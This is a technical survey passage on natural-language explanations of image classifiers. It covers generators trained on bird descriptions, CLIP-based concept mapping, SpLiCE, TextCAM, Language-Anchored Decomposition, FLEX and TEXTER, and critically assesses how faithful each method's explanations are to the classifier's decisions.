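Two classifiers can share all 8,192 features and both assign a photograph to the bronzed cowbird, but for different reasons. Suppose the first has large weights on features that respond to the red eye, while the second has zero weights on those features and large weights on features that respond to black plumage. The generator receives the same inputs for both, so it gives the same probability to every sentence. It may write "this is a black bird with a red eye" for either classifier, even though the red eye contributed only to the first one's decision.

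Training doesn't make up for this, because both L_R and the reward use the true species. The classifier's decisions play no role until the generator is in use. The system also supplies the word "because", by putting an opening such as "This is a bronzed cowbird because" before the generator's text.

The sentence is still connected to the classifier, because the generator can only pick up the colour of an eye from the photograph if the classifier's features encode it. A classifier that is right 84% of the time must also respond to something that distinguishes the species, and the marks that people mention are plausible candidates. Many of the sentences may therefore describe the decision correctly, but neither the training nor the evaluation shows which ones do.

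*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, also from 2016, raised the same objection to a system in which a game-playing agent's explanations came from a separate network, trained to reproduce human players' explanations of their strategy. It warned that these explanations "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear". Later tests on other image classifiers fit this warning. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, people read sentences from two generators trained on human-written text, then chose up to five of the classifier's neurons to switch off. Their choices changed the prediction in about 20% of cases, compared with 66% when the sentences were built from the classifier's own neurons.

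### What annotators leave out

The instructions to the workers restrict what the generator can report. Reed and colleagues asked for sentences that left out the background, so if the bird classifier recognised grebes partly by the water around them, the generator would probably describe the neck and beak without mentioning the water. Its explanations would therefore tend to miss background, which is a common source of error in image classifiers.

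*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that in other caption collections, too, the instructions affected how often people mentioned the number of objects or their positions. For *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017), workers saw a target photograph alongside six photographs of another species and wrote a sentence that would let a reader pick out the target. This task should produce more distinctive sentences than Reed and colleagues' instructions did. But the sentences still record differences that people noticed, and a network may separate the two species by other differences.

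In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) conclude that generators trained on human descriptions, including the 2016 one, reflect the annotators' reasoning rather than the model's. Their method uses no human explanations. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) tests a textual explanation by its effect on the prediction.

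### Feeding in the wrong species

An experiment in the 2016 paper shows how much the sentence depends on the name of the species. Hendricks and colleagues took photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, and gave the generator each photograph with each of the three names. With the correct name, the generator described the cliff swallow as having "a black crown a brown wing and a white breast". When the same photograph was labelled a painted bunting, it described a red belly and a blue head, although neither colour was in the photograph.

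For the oriole labelled as a painted bunting, the generator described a red belly, a green head and a yellow throat. Hendricks and colleagues took the red and yellow as a sign that the image still had some influence, since orioles are yellow-orange. This is doubtful, because the generator produced exactly the same sentence for the real painted bunting, so the colours could have come from the label alone. The swallow is better evidence for their view, because its sentence differed from the bunting's. With only three photographs, the experiment can't show how often the image influences the sentence.

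An explanation ought to change when the decision changes, so it is reasonable for the generator's sentence to depend on the species name. But the generator gave reasons for "painted bunting" even though the experimenters had supplied that name. In normal use, the name comes from the classifier, which is wrong for about one photograph in six, and the generator then gives reasons for the wrong species. A reader who can see the photograph might notice that the sentence describes a blue head on a brown bird, but is much less likely to notice a mix-up between two similar sparrows.

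### Checking each phrase against the photograph

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, tried to remove the invented attributes. They pointed out that if most birds of a species have a red beak, a generator can learn to write "red beak" without using the image. Their system keeps the 2016 generator but draws 100 sentences from it for each photograph, then chooses among them.

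A grammatical rule first splits each sentence into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face". A localisation model, trained on a separate collection of labelled images, then finds the region that best matches each phrase and scores the match. These scores are hard to compare across phrases, since a correct "yellow belly" may score far below a correct "yellow eye" because a belly has a less definite outline. Another network, the phrase-critic, therefore takes all the phrases, regions and scores and returns a single score for the sentence.

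To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues made ten false sentences for each image by changing attributes or parts in true ones, for example "yellow belly" to "yellow beak". If S_true and S_false are the critic's scores for a true and a false sentence, the loss is

max(0, S_false − S_true + 1)

which falls to zero once the true sentence leads by at least 1. In use, the system discards sentences to which the generator gives a log-probability of −5 or less, and picks the one with the highest critic score from the rest. Without this filter, a sentence that mentions a long neck twice could win, since both mentions match the image.

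Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether the phrases were true of 2,000 photographs, with three judgements for each. Every phrase was correct in 61.97% of the critic's sentences, compared with 52.10% when the system chose the most fluent sentence and 49.85% when it used the average localisation score. The paper's running text gives slightly lower figures of 59.67% for the critic and 51.49% for the most fluent sentence.

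The share of correct individual phrases rose only from 76.64% to 77.96%. Whole sentences improved more, so either the critic's sentences contain fewer phrases, and therefore fewer chances to be wrong, or the errors are concentrated in fewer sentences. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that whole sentences improved more because the critic was trained by comparing whole sentences. Still, 38% of the chosen sentences contain at least one false phrase. In one, the system wrote "red beak" for a bird with a black beak that was holding a red fruit.

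The critic can be accurate on other material. On FOIL, a collection of captions, some with a single wrong word, it separated correct captions from wrong ones with 87.00% accuracy. The best earlier system in the comparison reached 64.14%.

But the critic checks the sentence against the photograph without using the classifier. It can lower the score of a red belly on a brown bird, but not that of a pointed beak that is visible in the photograph and that the classifier didn't use. True but unused attributes pass whenever the localisation model finds them, and they are harder for a reader to catch than invented ones because the photograph confirms them.

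The critic could even remove a true account of a mistake. Suppose the classifier's features responded to the red fruit as they would to a red beak, and this raised the logit of the wrong species. "Because it has a red beak" would then be close to the true reason for the classifier's mistake, but a better critic would reject it because the bird doesn't have a red beak.

The same gap affects the system's explanations of why a bird is not another species. To explain why a cardinal is not a scarlet tanager, the system takes phrases from its explanation of a similar-looking tanager, finds the one that scores lowest on the cardinal's photograph, and negates it to say that the bird "does not have black wings". The two birds do differ in this way, but comparing the phrase with the photograph can't show whether black wings would have changed the classifier's decision.

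### Justification as a goal

Hendricks and colleagues aimed to justify decisions to non-experts and did not claim to report the classifier's reasoning. In 2016 they hoped later systems would look "deeper" into networks and begin to explain their internal mechanism. In 2018 they called their sentences "rationalizations" and contrasted them with explanations of a network's intermediate activations. Their journal article, Hendricks, Rohrbach and colleagues (2021), *Generating visual explanations with natural language*, keeps the two original conditions, that a sentence should distinguish the class and match the image, and the method made real progress by those standards.

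The defence works if the reader wants a justification. Someone learning to identify birds does, because the red eye is worth knowing about whether or not the network responded to it. But *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that justification and persuasion are goals of the explainer, which the recipient may not share. An accurate sentence about the beak doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether the classifier depends on water, and the developer may wrongly conclude from it that the classifier relies on the bird.

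This conflict is more serious because both the 2016 and the 2018 papers give users' trust as a reason to produce justifications. Yet the doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study were less accurate on wrong suggestions when they saw only a sentence than when they saw only a heatmap. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* compares the danger of misleading explanations to hiring and college admissions, where people have attributed decisions to qualities such as "leadership" or "originality" that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A candidate may really have shown leadership, just as the grebe may really have a red eye, even if that was not the reason for the decision.

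## Attaching dictionary words to a classifier's internal features

The 2016 generator learned which words go with which photographs from people's descriptions of birds. More recent methods start from a dictionary instead, and try to match each word to numbers the classifier computes. Training a classifier only on photographs and species labels doesn't link the word "pointed" to any of those numbers, so these methods get the link from CLIP, which has vectors for both images and words.

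### A linear map into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, passed the same ImageNet photographs through a classifier and through CLIP's image network. This gave them two vectors for each photograph x, the classifier's features f(x) and CLIP's image vector E_img(x). They then looked for a matrix W and a vector b that predict CLIP's vector from the classifier's features, by minimising

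(1/N) Σ_x ‖W f(x) + b − E_img(x)‖²

over N training photographs. This is ordinary linear regression, and it needs no labels and no change to the classifier. Once W and b are known, W f(x) + b lies in CLIP's space, and its cosine with a word's vector measures how well the word matches the classifier's features for that photograph. To get a vector for a phrase such as "red food", Moayeri and colleagues inserted it into several templates, such as "a photo of the large …", and averaged CLIP's vectors for the results.

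The same map gives the word a direction among the classifier's own features. If t is the word's vector, then

t · (W f(x) + b) = (Wᵀt) · f(x) + t · b

so the match (before the division by length that makes it a cosine) is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The weights, Wᵀt, are the word's direction. For example, suppose a classifier has three features, CLIP's space has two dimensions, the rows of W are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0), and t is (0.6, 0.8). Then Wᵀt is (0.6, 0.8, 1.2), and the third feature counts most towards the word. A strong match does not yet mean that the word influenced the decision, since the classifier may give those features no weight for the class in question.

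One can also fit a separate map from CLIP's space to the classifier's. Moayeri and colleagues found this less effective, possibly because most of their classifiers had more features than CLIP's space has dimensions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) fits maps in both directions.

It matters that W is linear, because a deep network in its place could learn to recognise things itself, and the words would then describe that network rather than the classifier. Linear maps did surprisingly well, predicting over 60% of the variation in the target model's vectors on new images for many of the model pairs that Moayeri and colleagues tried. With these maps, vision transformers trained without labels could sort photographs into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy, using only CLIP's vectors for the category names.

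Results for simpler properties were mixed. Most models recognised colours better than CLIP did, but the test consisted of 11 plain patches, one for each colour. In a collection of photographs labelled for 28 attributes, the word scores separated images with an attribute from images without it fairly well (an average AUROC of 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The scores were most reliable for parts of objects and least reliable for colours in these photographs.

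### Writing a vector as a few words

Cosines alone make a poor explanation, because a photograph of a grebe will match "bird", "feather", "beak" and hundreds of related words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, look for a few words that rebuild the vector together. Let z be CLIP's vector for an image, and let the columns of the matrix C be the vectors of the dictionary's words. SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

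‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ_i w_i, with every w_i ≥ 0

The first term measures the error in reconstructing z from the words. The second penalizes the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues set λ so that 5 to 20 words remained. They ruled out negative weights because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning.

Suppose the dictionary contains only "black", "beak" and "water", and their vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Their dot products with z, which also has length 1, are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Setting the derivative with respect to each word's weight to zero gives a weight equal to the dot product minus λ, or zero if the difference is negative. With λ = 0.25, "black" gets 0.55, "beak" gets 0.25 and "water" gets 0. The cosine between the rebuilt vector and z is about 0.94.

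CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in separate cones, so the average cosine is near zero between an image and a text but about 0.3 between two images or two texts. Before using the vectors, Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector, then rescale the results to length 1.

With 20 to 35 words per image, the rebuilt vectors classified scenes about as accurately as the originals (66% against 67%) but did worse on a dataset of everyday objects (83% against 92%). Their cosine similarity to the originals was low, often no higher than that of vectors rebuilt from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think that the words capture the meaning in CLIP's vectors and miss only noise. The random-direction vectors did much worse at classification, which supports this view. However, the test compares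 each vector with CLIP's text vectors for the class names, which favours a dictionary that also consists of CLIP text vectors.

SpLiCE explains only CLIP's vectors. Using it on the bird classifier would require replacing E_img(x) with the mapped features W f(x) + b, and any error in the map would carry over into the words.

### Missing words, synonyms and features without names

If the dictionary lacks the right word, the words closest to it in meaning take its place. If the small dictionary above had "face" instead of "beak", and the cosine between the two words were 0.6, the match with the image would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and "face" would get a weight of 0.05. The explanation would then be "black" with a little "face", which is vague but not obviously wrong. For the curly-coated retriever, a dog breed, Bhalla and colleagues got the words "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". This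 describes the breed well for anyone who knows it, but other readers might think the photographs showed a poodle.

Many ImageNet classes are species that one or two words can't describe, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the dictionary raised SpLiCE's accuracy considerably. But class names are useless in an explanation, since saying that an image shows a merganser because it matches "merganser" gives no reason for the decision.

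Near-synonyms cause a different problem. A tiny change in the photograph can change the words in the explanation without changing what they describe. Suppose the dictionary has both "beak" and "bill", with a cosine of 0.95 between them. If "beak" matches the image at 0.50 and "bill" at 0.48, "beak" gets the full weight of 0.25 and "bill" gets none. If the matches are swapped, the weights are too. If both match at 0.50, each gets 0.13, and both may be left out of a short list of top words.

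SpLiCE avoids the worst cases of this problem by dropping one of any two vocabulary entries whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.9. But it computes that similarity from CLIP's embeddings, so if CLIP places two words that close together, SpLiCE drops one of them even if a birdwatcher would distinguish them.

Some features have no name. In the three-word example, the words can account for at most 0.8² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 93% of the squared length of z, and the remaining 7% or more lies in directions for which the dictionary has no word. A longer dictionary would reduce this remainder, but the map into CLIP's space can also lose features, and a longer dictionary would not recover them. For the bird classifier, W would turn 8,192 features into 512 numbers, so at least 7,680 independent changes to the features would leave every word score unchanged, including changes that raise or lower a logit. If the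 classifier relied on a faint noise pattern from one photographer's camera, the pattern might have no effect on any word's score.

### Naming what a heatmap responds to

*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) attaches words to the individual features behind a heatmap. It keeps the weight w_j that Grad-CAM or a similar method gives each feature j, but replaces the feature grids with directions in CLIP's space.

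To find a feature's direction, it runs the training images through the classifier and picks out the images with the highest average value of the feature, and an equal number with the lowest. CLIP turns these images into vectors. A standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis, then finds the direction p_j that best separates the high group from the low group. For a new photograph in which feature j has the average value a_j, TextCAM computes

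T = Σ_j w_j a_j p_j

For example, a feature with a weight of 0.5 and an average value of 4 contributes 2p_j. TextCAM then writes T as a combination of a few dictionary words, much as SpLiCE does, with an extra penalty for choosing similar words.

If a classifier's logit is a weighted sum of these averages, feature j adds exactly w_j a_j to it, so the amounts in T come from the classifier. The directions depend on CLIP and on the choice of images, and they can be wrong even when the amounts are right. For example, if a feature responds to ripples, the high group may be mostly ducks on lakes and the low group mostly sparrows on branches. The direction between the groups then separates ducks from sparrows as well as water from land, and the nearest word may be "duck".

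Zhao and colleagues tested TextCAM on CLEVR, a set of artificial scenes with simple objects. They trained two classifiers on the same frozen features, one to tell cubes from balls and the other to tell red from blue. The two Grad-CAM heatmaps were almost identical in their example images, so they didn't show whether a classifier was using shape or colour. TextCAM's top word was the correct shape for the shape classifier and the correct colour for the colour classifier in all 100 test images for each, even though some scenes included yellow cylinders as a distraction.

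This is strong evidence that the words can depend on the classifier, because the images, the features and CLIP were the same for both. It is also an easy case, because the dictionary had only six words, "red", "blue", "yellow", "cube", "ball" and "cylinder", and CLIP recognizes all of them easily.

The other tests are weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs, clip art and two kinds of drawing, and TextCAM produced mostly shape words for the drawings and relatively more colour words for the clip art. One would expect the classifiers to use these features, but TextCAM gets its directions from differences between training images. Drawings without colour can't differ in colour, so the same pattern might appear whatever the classifier had learned.

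In a further experiment, a shape classifier had learned to associate shapes with colours. Switching off 175 of its 2,048 features raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 84.3%. A separate colour classifier picked out those features, so the improvement doesn't show that TextCAM's words were right. But TextCAM's top words did shift from colour to shape afterwards, as they should have.

### Fixing the words before the directions

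Language-Anchored Decomposition, introduced in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026), starts with words and then looks for matching directions in the classifier. Earlier methods such as CRAFT and FACE split a classifier's activations into a small set of directions and the amount of each direction at each place in the image, and a person then has to name the directions. Language-Anchored Decomposition instead uses CLIP to fix the amounts in advance and learns only the directions.

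For each class, a language model proposes short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat, and automatic filters reduce them to 25. The system then divides each photograph into a grid, usually 7 by 7, and makes one copy per cell with a red circle around that cell. CLIP scores every copy against every phrase. The scores form a matrix S with a row for each cell and a column for each phrase, and the classifier's activations form a matrix A with a row for each cell and a column for each feature. The system finds the matrix B, with no negative entries, that minimises

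½ ‖A − S Bᵀ‖²

Each column of B is the direction of one phrase in the classifier's feature space. For a new photograph, the system keeps B fixed and, without using CLIP, solves for the amounts of each phrase that best reconstruct the classifier's activations.

A phrase can end up labelling a part of the image that it doesn't describe. Suppose there are two cells, one showing a beak and the other water, with one feature and one phrase, "pointed beak". CLIP scores the phrase 0.3 at the beak and 0.1 at the water. If the feature is 6 at the beak and 2 at the water, B = 20 reconstructs both values exactly. If the feature is instead 2 at the beak and 6 at the water, the best B is 12, which gives 3.6 and 1.2. Solving for the amounts then gives 2/12 = 0.17 at the beak and 6/12 = 0.5 at the water, so the map labelled "pointed beak" is brighter on the water. With 25 phrases, another phrase might fit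 the water better, if the language model proposed one.

On 500 ImageNet classes, the classifier, a ResNet-34, almost always made the same prediction from the reconstructed activations as from the originals. Akash and colleagues also measured whether adding the top concepts restored the prediction (insertion) and whether removing them changed it (deletion).

| Method | Named concepts | Same prediction | Insertion | Deletion |
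|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | yes | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| The same without the language anchor | no | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE | no | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | no | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |

To remove the anchor, Akash and colleagues let the system learn the amounts in S along with the directions. The deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507, and they conclude that language guides the method towards directions that matter for the classifier's decisions.

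The drop is large, but the ablation removes both the words and the fixed amounts. A fairer control would keep S fixed and fill it with CLIP's scores for random phrases, or for phrases from another class. If the deletion score stayed near 0.9, the benefit would come from fixing the amounts and not from the meaning of the words. FACE also does well on deletion, scoring 0.939, without using any language.

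Results outside ordinary photographs were uneven. The deletion score was 0.954 on photographs of the retina, better than every competing method, but only 0.418 on skin lesions, where the named concepts tended to mark the edge of the lesion instead of the interior that dermatologists examine. On a vision transformer, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" marked the rock and water around a crocodile. The transformer's deletion score was just 0.02, but Akash and colleagues note that this figure isn't comparable because information reaches the transformer's output by a route that deletion doesn't affect.

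### Who compiles the dictionary

"Cold blooded" was never likely to work, since nobody can see it in a photograph. It got into the dictionary because a language model associates it with crocodiles. The methods differ widely in how they choose their words:

| Method | Size | Source | Treatment of near-synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-To-Concept | whatever the user enters | the user | left to the user |
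| SpLiCE | 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases | the most frequent ones in web captions | drops one of a pair with a cosine above 0.9 |
| TextCAM | 6 for CLEVR, 590 for drawings and photographs | ChatGPT, or the attributes of a data set | penalty for choosing similar words |
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | 25 phrases per class | a language model that receives the class name | keeps only phrases with cosines below 0.8 |

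If a language model generates the dictionary from the class name, the dictionary is short and relevant, and it tends to contain what a textbook would list. Akash and colleagues' filters reinforce this by favouring phrases that match the average image of the class. Their prompt also asks for context, so the phrases for basketball include "crowd in the background". But a language model is unlikely to propose a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray as a sign of pneumonia. If the classifier relies on the stamp, the explanation will have to use words for symptoms instead.

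A general dictionary is more likely to reveal unexpected associations. SpLiCE linked monarch butterflies in ImageNet with "lilac flowers", and Bhalla and colleagues found purple flowers in nearly half of the validation images of the butterfly. When they used a dictionary that earlier researchers had obtained from a language model, both classification and reconstruction got significantly worse. SpLiCE's own dictionary was deliberately very large, which may explain some of the difference. In Akash and colleagues' tests, too, increasing the number of phrases per class from 10 to 100 raised the deletion score from 0.860 to 0.956. As with Agarwal and colleagues' adjectives, a better score from a longer list is only weak evidence that the words mean the right thing.

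*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of linear map as Moayeri and colleagues, but has a language model and an image-text model compile a new dictionary for each photograph and predicted class. This makes the dictionary less likely to lack an obvious word. However, a wrong prediction also introduces words associated with the wrong class, as a wrong species name did for the 2016 generator.

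Another option is to learn the dictionary from data. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE's fixed list with DN-CBM, which learns its directions. Learned directions can fit the features more closely, but they have no names, so the problem of attaching words to them remains.

### The classifier's share and CLIP's share

The training photographs also affect what a word means. Suppose a bird classifier has a feature that is 1 for black plumage and 0 otherwise, but no feature for eye colour, while CLIP's vector contains a number that is 1 for red eyes and 0 otherwise. If 80% of the black birds in the training photographs have red eyes, and 10% of the other birds do, the best linear prediction of CLIP's number is 0.1 + 0.7 × (black plumage). Every black bird then scores 0.8 for "red eye", including one with white eyes, because the direction assigned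 to "red eye" in the classifier's feature space is the direction of black plumage.

Moayeri and colleagues' test on digits offers some reassurance that the map does not simply give classifiers CLIP's abilities, because most of the classifiers, when mapped into CLIP's space, recognised digits only slightly better than chance. But CLIP itself did poorly on handwritten digits, and a regression would not learn much about them from ImageNet. A red eye on a black bird is a harder case, because ordinary photographs contain the kind of correlation that produces a false match.

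Akash and colleagues argue that the classifier, not CLIP, determines which concepts their method keeps. They show that the concept scores are fairly uniform when they first come from CLIP, and spread out once the system fits them to the classifier's activations. This supports half of the claim, because the classifier does determine how much of each direction the explanation contains, but the direction's name still comes from CLIP. If someone swapped the labels "pointy ears" and "green eyes" after the fit, the prediction, insertion and deletion scores would not change. Those scores can show that a direction matters to the classifier, but a person can only check whether it has the right name by inspecting the maps.

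Fitting the map without the photographs is one way to reduce their influence. Moayeri and colleagues suggest using the classifier's final weights and CLIP's vectors for the class names instead. They think this might preserve the classifier's behaviour more faithfully.

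## Selecting the words that influenced the decision

A word can match a classifier's features well and still have no influence on the decision. Suppose a classifier computes two features, and a photograph of a bird on a lawn gives them the values (1, 4). The direction for "crown" is (1, 0) and the direction for "grass" is (0, 1). The dot product with the features is 1 for "crown" and 4 for "grass", so a method that ranks words by similarity ranks "grass" first. But the gradient of the logit is (3, 0). Adding 0.1 to the first feature raises the logit by 0.3, while adding 0.1 to the second changes nothing, so only "crown" influences the decision.

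Text-To-Concept ranks words by similarity, so it tends to describe whatever fills the photograph. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* gives an example in which Text-To-Concept explains the prediction "cat" with the word "cushions". Other methods use the logit's gradient to choose the words.

### Gradient weights in a sentence generator

The 2016 bird generator received the classifier's features but not their weights. *FLEX* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2019) supplies a version of these weights, weighting each feature grid as Grad-CAM does, by the logit's gradient averaged over the grid's cells. Within each layer, it converts the weights into positive shares that add up to 1 and keeps the smallest set of grids whose shares total more than 80%.

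It then links the grids to words from the human descriptions by counting how often they occur together. For a word w and a grid v, the score is the Dice coefficient:

2 × occur(w, v) / (count(w) + count(v))

Suppose a grid occurs in 500 training images, "belly" occurs in the descriptions of 400, and the two occur together in 300. "Belly" scores 600/900 = 0.67. "Bird" occurs in the descriptions of all 500 images that contain the grid, but it occurs in 10,000 descriptions overall, so it scores only 1,000/10,500 = 0.10, and the grid gets the word "belly".

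This procedure can only find words that appear in the human descriptions. Those descriptions leave out the background, so a grid that responds to water would get a word common in descriptions of water birds, such as "webbed".

FLEX follows the gradients from the last convolutional layer to the first and collects the words for the most important grids in a set D_r. It also uses D_I, the words in the human description of the photograph, and D_c, the words in all descriptions of the species. A word scores −log(|D_r|/|D|) if it is in D_r, where |D| is the size of the dictionary, and scores in the same way for D_I and D_c. The word's relevance is the sum of these scores.

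In Wickramanayake and colleagues' example of a cardinal, D_r contains only "red" and "crown", D_I contains six words and D_c contains eight. With a dictionary of 1,000 words, "crown" is in all three sets and gets about 16.2 points. "Cheekpatch" is in the two human sets, D_I and D_c, but not in D_r, and still gets about 9.9.

The generator again consists of two LSTMs, but it receives features weighted by their influence, with negative weights set to zero. Two cowbird classifiers that share their features but rely on different ones would therefore give it different inputs. For each word of the human sentence, the loss is

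−log p(w_t | earlier words, image) − λ max_i (r_i p_i)

where p_i is the probability of dictionary word i and r_i is its relevance. The first term still trains the generator to imitate people. The second rewards it for giving a relevant word a high probability, but because of the maximum, only one word counts at each step. If "crown" has a probability of 0.3 and "cheekpatch" has 0.6, the products are about 4.8 and 6.0. Training then raises the probability of "cheekpatch", even though that word came only from the human descriptions.

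### The occluded cardinal

Wickramanayake and colleagues motivated FLEX with an experiment on one photograph, which the classifier identified as a cardinal with 0.958 confidence. People identify the species by its black cheek patch. Covering the patch lowered the confidence to 0.774, but covering the crown lowered it to 0.673, so the classifier seems to have relied more on the crown.

This is good evidence because it comes from changing the photograph and rerunning the classifier. But the cheek patch clearly mattered too, and the crown's effect could be larger partly because a larger area was covered. A sentence that mentioned only the crown would be accurate but would omit a feature whose effect on the confidence was nearly two-thirds as large.

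Wickramanayake and colleagues introduced a score called DREL to test their generated sentences, rather than covering parts of the photographs. For birds, they found the body part nearest the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap and took the words for that part from the human description. DREL is the share of these words that also appear in the generated sentence.

| Generator | DREL on birds |
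|---|---|
| FLEX | 17.85 |
| FLEX without the relevance term | 16.48 |
| The 2016 generator | 15.67 |
| Neither weighted features nor the relevance term | 13.67 |

FLEX beat the 2016 generator by about two points, but its score was still low. If the scores are percentages, as they appear to be, FLEX's sentences leave out more than four-fifths of the words that DREL checks for. The scores also depend heavily on the species. When Wickramanayake and colleagues tested on two species left out of training, FLEX scored 36.72, but the 2016 generator's score also doubled, to 32.35.

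DREL is also not an independent test of FLEX. Grad-CAM's heatmap uses the same kind of averaged gradients that FLEX feeds to its generator, so the score partly measures whether the generator's output reflects information it was given. DREL can't detect a wrong attribute either. If the brightest point is on the beak, "red beak" and "black beak" both get credit for "beak".

In a further test, on misclassified birds, Wickramanayake and colleagues counted an explanation as a correct insight if the true and predicted species shared every feature it mentioned. 70.51% of FLEX's explanations met this criterion, but a vague sentence can meet it easily because many pairs of species share a short bill and a speckled breast.

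### Matching phrases to a synthesized image

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto's TEXTER method needs no human descriptions. It is designed to isolate the features behind a decision before searching for words. They published it in December 2025 and presented it in the Findings of CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

First, it applies integrated gradients to the classifier's internal features, with zeros as the baseline, and picks the six features with the highest scores. If the logit is a weighted sum, a feature's score is its weight multiplied by its value. In the opening example, the first feature gets 3 × 1 = 3 and the second gets 0 × 4 = 0. Unlike the gradient alone, the score takes into account how much of the feature the photograph contains.

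TEXTER then synthesizes an image that makes the six features as large as possible. The optimization method, MACO, adjusts the positions of the patterns in the image but fixes the strength of each spatial frequency, to keep the result closer to a natural photograph. TEXTER crops six patches from this image and runs them through the classifier. A linear map takes their features into CLIP's space, where TEXTER ranks 130 candidate phrases by their average cosine similarity to the patches. For the cat on the cushions, the top phrase is "whisker spots".

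After TEXTER chooses the six features, it synthesizes an image without using the original photograph again. If one of the features responds to both red crowns and red berries, the image may show berries that aren't in the photograph.

### Sparse autoencoders

Features that respond to several things are a particular problem in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. TEXTER handles these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the classifier's features into a longer list of units, most of which are zero for any one image.

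Suppose a crown adds (1, 0) to a classifier's two features, grass adds (0, 1), and water adds (1, 1). The features (2, 2) could then represent either water or crown and grass together. A sparse autoencoder with one unit for each of the three, limited to one active unit at a time, would represent (2, 2) as water with an activation of 2.

In general, the encoder computes a value for every unit and sets all but the K largest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the features from what remains. If Ψ(f) is the list of units for the features f, and D is the decoder's matrix, training minimises

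‖f − D Ψ(f)‖²

TEXTER's autoencoder has eight times as many units as the classifier has features, and it keeps 10% of them active. That still leaves four active units for every five original features, so the description is sparse only relative to the autoencoder's total number of units.

Yamauchi and colleagues ran the synthesized images through the classifier to check them. The table gives the share of images that the classifier assigned to the same class as the original photograph. The DINO models learned their features without labels.

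| Classifier | Without the autoencoder | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Vision transformer | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| DINO vision transformer | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The autoencoder made the method work for transformers but worsened it for the other networks. A high share of the synthesized images must get the same class as the originals, because an image that the classifier doesn't recognise as a cat is a poor source of reasons for "cat". But a matching class doesn't show that the classifier had the same reasons for both images. The six units were chosen because they raise the logit of that class, so an image that excites them should get the same label anyway. Even with the autoencoder, the cosine between the vision transformer's logits for the original and synthesized images was only 0.44.

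Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) give another reason for doubt in *Don't trust your eyes*. They found that networks process synthesized images of this kind largely along different paths from natural images. They also built networks in which a unit's synthesized image is unrelated to its response to natural images. In one, a small added circuit detects whether the input is a natural photograph or a synthesized image and routes the signal accordingly, so a unit can respond to feathers in photographs while its synthesized image shows a donut. Altering all the last-layer images in this way lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.4 percentage points.

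Such a circuit would have to be built deliberately, and MACO may produce more natural images than older methods. But a phrase that correctly describes TEXTER's image could still describe something the classifier did not respond to in the photograph.

### Testing the chosen phrases

Yamauchi and colleagues compared TEXTER's phrases with phrases drawn at random from the same list of candidates. They used CLIP to measure how well each method's phrases matched TEXTER's synthesized images for 100 photographs from PASCAL VOC, whose images often contain several objects. For ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.2271, Text-To-Concept 0.2073 and random phrases 0.2050.

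The gap is small partly because the random phrases come from a list of 130 candidates compiled for the predicted class, so almost any choice will suit the class. A language model that receives only the class name generated 100 of the candidates.

A more serious problem is that TEXTER chose its phrases because they matched the synthesized images. When Yamauchi and colleagues used the original ImageNet photographs instead, Text-To-Concept scored highest (0.3174), ahead of TEXTER (0.3108) and random phrases (0.3079). Each method scores best on the images it used to choose its phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues regard the result on the photographs as a measure of description and the result on the synthesized images as closer to the decision, which is reasonable only if the synthesized images isolate what drove the decision.

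The appendix to the 2025 paper contains a better test, which doesn't use the synthesized images. For each phrase, a network called CLIPSeg marks the matching regions of the photograph. The insertion test adds these regions to a blank image, starting with the best match, and records the score of the predicted class. The deletion test removes them from the photograph in the same order, much like the deletion tests for heatmaps. The result of each test is the area under the curve of these scores.

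| Classifier | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random phrases | 0.4822 | 0.2999 |
| ResNet-50 | Text-To-Concept | 0.4810 | 0.3080 |
| ResNet-50 | TEXTER | 0.4901 | 0.2797 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | Random phrases | 0.5077 | 0.3383 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | Text-To-Concept | 0.4977 | 0.3380 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | TEXTER | 0.5494 | 0.2880 |

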